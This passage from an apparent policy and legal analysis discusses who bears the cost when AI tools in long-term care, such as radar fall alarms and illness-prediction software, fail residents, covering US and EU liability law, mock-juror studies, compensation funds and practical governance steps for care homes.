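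Software that gives a nurse a fall-risk score and the reasons for it might be exempt from FDA review. A radar detector would not be exempt on the same grounds, because it analyses signals and alerts aides who may have no clinical training. It may still avoid review if its maker sells it as a safety alarm with no medical purpose.

The fourth condition is based on the assumption that a professional who can see the reasons for a recommendation will catch its errors, but the experiments on explanations give little support for this. The condition can also weaken the nurse's position in court. The developer avoided review because the nurse could check the recommendation herself, so it can argue that she should have done so.

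FDA review does not normally protect a developer from being sued. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the agency's most demanding review. But most devices go through an easier process, which clears them for sale because they are similar to an existing product and generally leaves such claims open.

### Contracts that move the cost to the home

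The contract between the home and the developer can matter more than how much each was at fault. Business software contracts often cap what the supplier owes the customer, for example at one year's fees. Some also contain an indemnity, under which the customer repays the supplier for claims that arise from using the product. Suppose the home pays $12,000 a year for its sensors, a court awards the man $100,000, and the home and developer are equally at fault. If the home pays the whole award, a cap of one year's fees could limit what it recovers from the developer to $12,000, rather than $50,000. If an indemnity covers the claim, the home could bear the full $100,000.

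| Contract | Home bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Developer's liability to the home capped at a year's fees, and the home has paid the man in full | $88,000 | $12,000 |
| Home indemnifies the developer | $100,000 | $0 |

These terms do not bind the man, who never signed them, so he can still sue both the home and the developer. But a developer that bears none of the cost has less reason to fix the detector, and a small home may not have the money to honour its promise.

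### How mock jurors judge people who use AI

Few injury claims reach a jury, but lawyers base settlements on what they think a jury would do. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a doctor's treatment of a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians.

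| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups judged most harshly the doctor who rejected advice to give standard care. When the advice was unusual, rejecting it gave the doctor little or no protection. Legal scholars had expected it to protect the doctor, since malpractice law traditionally favours standard care. Among US adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in the first experiment to 0.71 in the second. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the drop could also be due to the two experiments recruiting participants through different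 companies.

Missing a fall is more like missing something on a scan than choosing a dose. In a 2025 experiment, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI and 50% did when the AI also missed the bleed. The figure was 72.9% when the AI had found the bleed, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page from AZmed, which sells such software. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were less likely to side against a radiologist who disagreed with the AI if they were told how often it was wrong.

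Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how jurors assign blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study in which 282 mock jurors considered another case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, 74.7% sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, although the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion.

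None of these experiments involved care workers. If the results carry over, the lack of an alert from the sensor might help the man's carer slightly, while an alert that she failed to answer would count heavily against her. She would then want the jury to hear how many false alarms the system produced. The results also suggest that a worker who fears a lawsuit is safer agreeing with the software, even when she has good reason to doubt it, which adds a legal motive to automation bias. Participants judged only the doctor, so the experiments do not show how a jury would divide damages between a worker, an employer and a developer.

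### The European Union's new product liability rules

In Europe, the man's claim against the developer is about to become easier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December.

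Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An online service counts as a component if the product needs it to work. One example in the European Union's explanatory recitals is a service that tracks someone's health through a product's sensors. The manufacturer of the radar sensor can therefore be liable for mistakes by another company that analyses its readings, provided the manufacturer authorised the connection. A sensor that becomes unsafe when the internet connection drops may also be defective.

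Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the people it is meant for and, if its purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to do so. The recitals mention smoke alarms, which are similar to fall alarms. A warning in the manual cannot make a defective product safe. A developer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias thought nobody could fairly be blamed in this situation, but the Directive lets the injured person claim from the developer without showing that anyone was to blame.

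Whether one missed fall makes an alarm defective remains an open question. The man can argue that the alarm failed to perform its only function when it stayed silent while he lay on the floor for six hours. The developer can reply that no detector catches every fall, that it advertised a detection rate of 95%, and that a product is not defective just because a better one exists. The man's case would be much stronger if he could show that the alarm caught far fewer falls than advertised, or regularly missed a common kind, such as a slow slide from the bed.

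The Directive gives him two kinds of help with proof. First, once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them. Second, the court must presume some facts unless the developer disproves them:

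| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The developer withheld evidence it had to disclose, the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctioned in normal use |
| The defect caused the harm | The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
| Either or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the defect or the causal link is likely |

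The last row matters most for learned systems. The man would have to show that a defect was likely, but he would not have to explain how the neural network works or prove that its complexity made his case harder to prove. He might show a likely defect by comparing the home's fall records with its alert log, if the home kept both.

The developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. It is usually still liable for a defect introduced by its own later update. It cannot reduce the man's compensation on the grounds that the home cut its rounds, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the home. A contract cannot limit what it owes him. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can claim against the importer.

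The resident may not receive all of the compensation. If he dies, his heirs can continue the claim. A health insurer that paid his hospital bills can take over that part of the claim. This helps with small claims, because an insurer with hundreds of similar cases can afford an expert.

The Directive has four important limits:

- **Type of harm.** It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological injury, as well as damage to property and private data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. An algorithm that wrongly cuts someone's care budget, or a summariser that plays down women's needs, falls outside it unless an injury follows.
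- **Who is liable.** The home is not normally a manufacturer. It could become one if it built the system for its own use or substantially changed it. Otherwise the man's claim against the home depends on national law.
- **Older products.** Sensors that reached the market before the date stay under the old rules, unless a later change is large enough to make them legally new products.
- **Time.** He must sue within three years of when he knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and who was liable. His right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

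### How far EU countries have got

Each member state must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. About four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm found no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

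Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent parliament a bill by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

The delay matters because, under general EU law, a person usually cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it into national law. A German resident injured in January because a new sensor failed could use the new presumptions. An Austrian resident with the same injury might have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can, or sue the state for adopting the Directive late.

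National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland will keep holding manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden have also proposed making it easier to show that proof is too difficult, and the courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

### The AI Act and the abandoned liability directive

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, some of which are used in long-term care.

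| System | Likely status under the Act |
|---|---|
| AI that a public body uses to grant, cut or withdraw care benefits | High-risk |
| Formula whose rules people wrote entirely, as in Arkansas | Probably not AI under the Act |
| Rostering AI that assigns tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits | High-risk |
| Software that only calculates how many carers a building needs | Probably not high-risk |
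| Pain or clinical risk score that is a medical device needing outside assessment | High-risk |
| Fall alarm sold as safety equipment | Depends on the product rules that apply to it, and often not high-risk |
| Tool that drafts care notes | Usually not high-risk |

The Act therefore treats similar dangers differently. The duties that apply to rostering software may not apply to a fall alarm, even though a resident could be left on the floor all night if the alarm fails.

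The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, build in automatic logging and design it so people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, give oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must also assess the effects on people's rights before using many of these systems.

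These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the AI Act lists, such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement, and a missing log can count as a breach. Until these duties apply, an injured resident can't use a breach of them to establish that presumption.

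The European Commission also proposed rules for negligence claims in 2022. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It would have covered deployers as well as developers. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that parts of it were not yet in force.

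Kokalari's reply does not help someone who needs compensation for an injury, though the withdrawal hurts the man in the example less than its critics might suggest. He can bring a claim against the developer under the new Product Liability Directive, and he can use ordinary documents to prove that the home decided to cut its rounds. The abandoned rules would matter more to him if the home's fault lay in how it had adjusted or supervised a complicated high-risk model.

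### The United Kingdom

A resident in Britain can sue a care home for its own negligence and for that of its staff. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers liable for defective goods without proof of carelessness. The Act probably covers a radar sensor, but it is unclear whether it covers an online service that analyses the sensor's readings, because Parliament passed it long before software was delivered online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of the product liability rules in 2025.

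Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU's new Directive by 9 December 2026, according to *Transposition Time*, a note from the law firm CMS. A resident in Belfast could then have a stronger claim over the same alarm than a resident in Liverpool.

### Four proposals for who should bear the cost

Care requires a **professional** in the room, who can notice what no sensor or formula will. Liability gives that person a reason to check the software, and it is fair when a nurse ignores obvious pain because an app gave a low score. It works badly for the man's carer, who received no warning and had no say over the rounds. A doctor usually has insurance, but a care aide on a low wage cannot afford to compensate the man for six hours on the floor.

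One proposal would make the care home pay for any harm from AI it uses, whoever was at fault, and then recover what it could from the developer. The family would have one obvious defendant and would not need to understand the software. The home also chooses the product, can insist on seeing its test results, decides how many carers work at night and can buy insurance. But a home with an alarm that catches 95% of falls would pay for the other 5%, while a home with no alarm would pay nothing under this rule, even though its residents might lie on the floor for longer. A fairer rule would cover every resident left on the floor for hours, whether or not the home used AI. Under either rule, a small nonprofit home might have to raise its fees to afford the insurance.

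One argument for making the developer pay is that a single correction to its software can protect residents in every home that uses it. The developer also has the test results, and it can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers through the price. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared the situation to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. But a developer can't make a home keep enough staff to answer its alarms. If it pays only for missed falls, it may also make the fall detector so sensitive that carers get too many false alarms. A young company may also close before it pays anyone.

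A no-fault fund could pay injured residents within weeks, without proof that anyone was careless or that a product was defective. Speed matters because injured residents need treatment and care immediately, and several plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth and Brookdale cases died before their cases ended. New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme for accidental injuries of all kinds since 1974, and in return injured people largely gave up the right to sue for compensation. A narrow fund need not be expensive. If one resident in 1,000 were seriously injured by a missed fall each year, and the average payment were $100,000, the fund would cost $100 per resident per year before administration.

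A compensation fund could charge higher contributions to homes and developers with worse records, and reclaim money from those that were seriously negligent. Both measures respond to the usual objection to a fund, which is that careless companies would no longer pay for the harm they cause.

| Who pays | Can they prevent the harm? | Can they pay? | Does the resident get compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
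| Professional | Only what they can see and have time to act on | Doctors usually, care aides rarely | Often not, unless the employer pays |
| Care organisation | Yes, through staffing, checks and choice of product | Usually, if insured | Probably, if the rule does not require fault |
| Developer | Yes, for faults in the product | Large companies can, small ones may not | Only if the product was defective |
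| No-fault fund | Only indirectly, through its charges | Yes, if contributions are high enough | Yes, and soonest |

A fund that pays first and then recovers the money from the home and the developer would serve the man on the floor better than any of the other three options. He would not have to argue over whose failure mattered more, because that dispute would be left to organisations that can afford experts. The Product Liability Directive lets member states use more limited schemes, which compensate victims of defective products when nobody is liable under the Directive, or when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist.

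A fund would also need reliable figures to set fair contributions. A home that records every fall and every missed alert would look worse than one that records neither, so the fund would have to check the records or charge more to homes that do not keep them.

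## Building responsibility into design, purchase and daily use

Compensation comes after a resident has been hurt. In several of the cases so far, someone could have found the fault earlier at little cost, for example by checking a few dozen Arkansas assessments by hand or trying South Australia's cameras in a few rooms first. Researchers, care providers and organisations for older people have proposed ways to make such checks routine. Most of the proposals are sensible, but few come with evidence that they protect residents.

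### What research on responsible design has found

Lukkien, Nap and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Long-Term Care*, looked for papers explaining how to design or introduce AI responsibly in older people's care. They screened 3,339 papers and kept 25, of which 12 were about care robots and seven about monitoring or smart homes. Nineteen contained no primary research. Only eight reported measures that someone had taken, and half of those were about protecting privacy in a specific system. The search ended in September 2020 and covered only academic work, so it missed language models and companies' private work.

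The papers differed on how much people should be involved. Several argued that AI should assist human carers, or replace them only when none was available. One called for as little human involvement as possible, so that a person would look into someone's home through the robot only to judge a possible emergency. Oversight and privacy conflict here, because the more closely a person checks a monitoring system, the more of the resident's private life that person sees.

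The same team then interviewed 24 care professionals in the Netherlands, 13 of them nurses, for *AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Long-Term Care*. Participants considered two imaginary dashboards. One displayed data from devices in clients' homes and coloured it red, orange or green. The other also predicted emergencies, such as falls, and recommended what to do. Two-thirds of the participants had a formal role in introducing digital technology, and no clients took part.

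The researchers drew seven requirements from the interviews:

- Staff and clients regularly discuss which data to collect.
- The system prompts staff without deciding for them.
- It gains new functions only as users' trust and experience grow.
- It suits different clients and workers.
- Its design and staff training guard against bias and narrow thinking.
- Caregivers help to design it and can correct it.
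- Using it becomes a normal part of the work.

The last requirement can conflict with the second. One nurse wondered whether staff would still have the right to say "I see it differently", while a data specialist wanted a process that caregivers could not work around. In the specialist's organisation, the coordinating practitioner and the manager must discuss every client the algorithm flags, but caregivers still decide what to do.

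Staff can be required to discuss a warning and still be free to reject it, provided they can also correct the system. Another nurse described an autistic man who often retreats to his room because company overstimulates him. A system might flag this as a risk of loneliness. If it does so every week, the discussion will become a formality, so staff need a way to record that this is normal for him.

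Co-design, in which future users help design a system, does not always reveal the system's risks. *Making Co-Design More Responsible* (Lukkien, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues, 2024) examines the design of a dashboard for professional carers of people with dementia, which combined data on movement, sleep, mood, medicines and the like. The project first gathered the views of 146 people in the Netherlands, Italy, Taiwan and Denmark, 108 of them in Taiwan. Smaller groups then ranked the data, sketched screens and tried a clickable prototype. Separately, project members took part in workshops and a survey about the dashboard's possible benefits and harms.

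The users mostly wanted a dashboard that would pick out urgent changes. They raised privacy throughout, but said little about information overload or staying in control until they worked on prototypes. Only one user mentioned training. The project members had more doubts about whether the dashboard was feasible, and more practical ideas for making it safe, such as a button for reporting wrong results and alarm thresholds set for each client.

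Users also disagreed about who should see the data. Some wanted to limit access to particular carers, while others wanted to include all carers and, if desired, the family. Some wanted to examine all the data, although others had argued that showing only the important changes would better protect privacy. People with dementia and their family carers took part only in the first step, before there was a prototype to try. The study compared the ideas each exercise produced and did not measure effects on care.

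### Residents' needs and the Oxford guidance

A well-designed tool may still be wrong for the people who live with it. Solaiman (2024), in *Legal and Ethical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence for Residents*, proposes judging AI by residents' social, psychological and mobility needs. For example, a bed-exit alarm may bring a carer quickly, but if the carer always tells the resident to lie down again, the resident will walk less and grow weaker. If the alarm replaces routine checks, the resident may sleep better or miss the company.

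Solaiman identifies four concerns: threats to residents' autonomy, biased algorithms that undermine Medicare coverage, privacy rules that may keep developers from training accurate systems, and consent from people whose cognition may decline. The privacy concern complicates the Dutch professionals' advice to collect only essential data, because a developer that has no records of people with advanced dementia cannot find out whether its tool works for them. The framework is a legal scholar's argument and has not been tested in a trial.

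In Britain, the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and several partners began work in February 2024 on guidance for generative AI, which produces text and other content. More than 70 people and organisations took part, including people who receive care, families, care workers, providers, suppliers and officials. The institute's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* (2025) describes the use of AI as responsible if it supports the values of care and does not "undermine, harm or unfairly breach" them. These values include human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing. The word "unfairly" leaves room for compromises, such as a bedroom sensor that reduces a resident's privacy with her agreement.

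The collaboration produced a pledge for suppliers, guidance for care providers and a statement by care workers. The statement, the Careworkers' Charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* (2024), came out of a meeting of frontline staff from England, Wales and Scotland. It sets out what they need in order to use generative AI confidently and safely.

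In interviews for the project, many care workers said they had not started using generative AI, mainly because they were unsure of the policies and already had other systems. Others used it to draft care plans or look up a client's symptoms. The white paper warns that if a worker asks a chatbot how to help someone up after a fall, the answer may sound reasonable but not be the safest. Here, the collaboration's definition would require the supplier to be open about the risk, the employer to tell staff when they may consult a chatbot, and the worker to follow the resident's own care plan.

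Little evidence so far suggests that the guidance has changed practice. As of April 2025, the collaboration had not published its evaluation of AI governance. Social workers who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute that year still had little guidance from their employers. The Homecare Association's *New guidance on AI in care delivery* (2025) describes a separate guide with a similarly narrow basis, three meetings of care providers.

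Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Reinmund and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in the provision of long-term care*, criticise policies that start from staff shortages and look for tasks to automate. They want policymakers to start from the values of care instead, but acknowledge that writing the UK guidelines exposed tensions. A home that cannot fill its night shift may face one of these tensions when considering a sensor that would keep residents safer but leave them alone for longer.

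### What care providers and AARP want

In February 2026, two American associations of care providers answered a government request for advice on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care. LeadingAge (2026) represents more than 5,400 nonprofit and other mission-driven organisations, and AHCA/NCAL (2026) represents most of the country's nursing homes.

LeadingAge and AHCA/NCAL agree with AARP that people must oversee AI. LeadingAge wants a qualified professional to review every AI-influenced decision before a patient loses care, and wants the patient to know which data led to a denial. AHCA/NCAL wants continuing checks on how often staff override a tool. AARP calls human oversight "not optional", especially for AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own and compound errors that are hard to detect or reverse.

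The three groups differ more on regulation. AARP wants thorough evaluation before AI spreads widely in long-term care. LeadingAge wants federal standards for AI in clinical decisions, but prefers guidance based on general principles for software that is not a medical device, because detailed requirements could exclude small providers. AHCA/NCAL would make developers test clinical tools on different age groups and disclose what data they used for training. It also wants a public register of tools, but does not want homes to face new paperwork whenever a product changes.

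The associations' positions suit their members, who would like developers and the government to do more of the work. The associations still have a good argument, since a developer can test a product once for hundreds of homes. Many homes also have little money for tests. According to AHCA/NCAL, nursing homes' profit margin across all payers was 0.4% in 2023, and 43% of assisted-living communities have only four to ten residents. A 2009 law paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records but left out most long-term care providers. Both associations now want public money for the providers it left out.

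AARP says AI can reduce the strain on family carers only if developers design it to supplement their work and not to redistribute or intensify it. For example, a monitoring system may save staff time at night by sending alerts to a daughter's phone and waking her instead.

### A responsibility map for one tool

The Oxford white paper describes responsibility as shared among government, developers and users. That is fair as a general principle, but it can leave each of them waiting for someone else to act. A provider can reduce this risk by assigning every task to a particular person.

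The table below covers a hypothetical tool from the decision to build it until a home stops using it. The tool uses vital signs, medicines and care notes to predict which residents will become seriously ill within a week. The last column shows whether each step is supported by some evidence or rests on expert opinion. The evidence is indirect, since none of it shows that a step reduced injuries in care homes.

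| Stage | Responsible role | Power the role needs | Record it leaves | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to build | Developer's head of product | Cancel the project | What the tool predicts and how staff could respond | Evidence: a poor choice of target biased a health algorithm |
| Testing | Developer's clinical safety lead | Delay the sale | Missed cases and false warnings, by age, disability and dementia | Evidence: basic checks exposed faults in Arkansas |
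| Contract | Care home's owner | Refuse the product | Signed terms and the developer's written answers | Expert opinion |
| Local trial | Director of nursing | Stop the launch | Predictions compared with what happened | Evidence: South Australia's trial revealed excessive false alerts |
| Training | Home manager | Pay for staff time | Who practised, including on wrong predictions | Mixed evidence from experiments with clinicians |
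| Override and appeal | Nurse on shift | Examine the resident and call a doctor, whatever the score | The nurse's first view, the score, the action and any family concern | Evidence for recording one's own view first; expert opinion on appeals |
| Incident reporting | Home manager | Report outside the company | Harm, near misses and the developer's reply | Expert opinion |
| Audit | Independent clinician | See the records of all residents, flagged or not | Results and required corrections | Evidence: paired tests found gender bias in care summaries |
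| Withdrawal | Director of nursing | Switch off the tool and restore manual checks | The limit agreed in advance, and the date and reason for stopping | Expert opinion |

**Choosing what to predict.** The developer can choose the wrong thing to predict before writing any code. James Lomastro, a policy analyst writing in Generations, describes a widely used health algorithm that treated the cost of people's care as a measure of their medical need and produced significant racial bias as a result. The developer of the deterioration tool could make a similar mistake by predicting hospital transfers because they are easy to count. A resident who has asked never to go to hospital would then appear to be at low risk, however ill she became.

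**Testing on the right people.** AHCA/NCAL wants developers to test tools in real long-term care settings, on people who have several chronic conditions. The choice of measure matters too. LeadingAge asks for AI outputs to be accurate at least 95% of the time, but this would be a poor test for the deterioration tool. Suppose that four of a home's 100 residents become seriously ill in a week:

| Tool | Ill residents caught | False warnings | Overall accuracy |
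|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives a warning | 0 of 4 | 0 | 96% |
| Gives 13 warnings | 3 of 4 | 10 | 89% |

The useless tool passes LeadingAge's test, while the useful one fails it. A buyer would learn more by asking what share of ill residents a tool identifies and how many warnings a nurse must check to find one. The second tool identifies 75% of ill residents, and a nurse must check about four of its warnings to find one.

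**Contract terms.** AHCA/NCAL says that many AI vendors make providers sign indemnities that shift all liability to the provider, and it asks the government for standard contracts that would share the risk more evenly. A good contract would also give the home the test results and activity logs, require notice before the developer changes the model, and let the home end the contract without penalty if the tool performs badly. A home with ten residents has little chance of winning such terms by itself, which is a strong reason for a standard contract.

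Lomastro wants buyers to get written answers to four questions before they sign: how the tool's performance varies with age and disability, whom the training data leave out, what happens when the tool and a professional disagree, and who governs its use.

The home can first run the tool without showing its warnings to staff, who continue their usual checks. It can then compare the predictions with what happened, since the warnings did not influence anyone's care. If the tool caught 15 of 20 residents who became ill, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%. The home with 100 residents would see 20 such cases in five weeks, but at the same rate of illness, a home with eight would need about 14 months. Small homes would have to pool their results or rely on a trial conducted by an association or a public body.

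Nurses should practise on cases where the tool is wrong, and record their own view before they see its score. One project member in the dementia study also suggested advising carers to form their own judgement first.

Counting overrides can help a home find problems, but Lomastro asks whether a practitioner who disagrees must log the override as an exception. If only disagreement requires extra typing, a busy nurse has a reason to agree. Designers can avoid this by requiring the same brief explanation whether the nurse accepts or rejects the prediction.

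**Reporting incidents.** One AHCA/NCAL member pointed out that a tool may detect subtle changes in residents and so put the organisation at risk if nobody acts on them. An ignored warning stays in the log, where a family's lawyer may find it. This gives a home a reason to have enough staff to respond, but also a reason to delete the log. The developer or an independent body should therefore keep a second copy and properly protect residents' privacy.

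AHCA/NCAL also proposes a national system for reporting harm from AI tools, modelled on the FDA's MedWatch for medical products. This would help reveal faults that are rare in any one home. If a tool misses infections in people who take steroids, which can mask a fever, each home may see only one case a year and put it down to bad luck, while a national body could see hundreds.

**Auditing and withdrawing the tool.** Reviewing only the tool's warnings won't reveal the residents it missed, so the auditor should look up the earlier scores of every resident who died, went to hospital or became seriously ill in the home. The owner and the director of nursing should agree in advance on what result would make them stop using the tool, such as its flagging fewer than half of these residents over three months. Otherwise, they may keep finding reasons to give it more time.

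A home that has cut its routine checks may find it hard to switch the tool off. A Dutch nurse foresaw that a client might refuse AI-supported care after staff had come to depend on it. Staff would then need their "old-fashioned skills", which might no longer fit into their normal work. AHCA/NCAL already recommends manual procedures for when digital systems fail. Practising them a few times a year would also prepare the home to withdraw the tool for good.

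### Telling and hearing residents and families

Only 9% of older adults in an AARP survey said that a health care provider had ever explained that AI was part of their care. Six in ten did not know whether their provider used it. The survey asked about health care in general, but care home residents also cannot question a tool they have never heard of.

Before using the deterioration tool, the home should tell residents and their representatives what the tool predicts, which records it uses, who sees the score and whether any routine checks will stop. One AHCA/NCAL member suggests labelling records to show what AI recommended and which person verified it. A daughter reading her mother's notes would then know whom to ask.

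LeadingAge wants patients and families to know how to appeal AI-influenced decisions. But a low score from the deterioration tool may mean that nobody examines a resident, even though no one formally decided against it, so there is no formal decision to appeal. A daughter who says her mother is not herself should be able to have a nurse examine her mother that day, whatever the score, because she may have noticed a change that nobody recorded.

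Consent is harder when a resident has dementia. Solaiman stresses obtaining consent before using AI and discussing how care should continue if the resident's cognition declines. Lukkien and colleagues' review describes a similar idea, forward-looking consent, in which people state their wishes about privacy while they still can. These wishes deserve weight, but a woman who accepted a bedroom sensor at 75 may find it frightening at 85.

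Staff must pay attention to how a resident reacts now, as well as to her earlier wishes. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots*, which draws on studies of the Paro and Lovot robots in long-term care, recommends considering both what residents say and their non-verbal cues. A resident can push away a robot or pull a blanket over a sensor, but she has no way to show distress at software that processes her records without her noticing. Her earlier wishes and the person who represents her matter more for such tools.

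Lomastro argues that older and disabled people should have a vote on how an organisation uses AI, because an advisory seat gives them no real authority. A home could include residents and relatives in the group that approves AI tools, and let them help decide what result would make the home stop using one. People with early dementia could take part if the home explained the choices clearly and let them try the product. The proposal is based on principle and experience, and there is no evidence yet that it leads to safer purchases.

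Relatives do not always want what the resident wants. Some of the Dutch professionals worried that families who saw a warning would press carers to intervene even when the client found intervention unnecessary or unwelcome. The care plan should therefore state who may see the score, who may decide for the resident if she cannot, and which treatments she has already refused.
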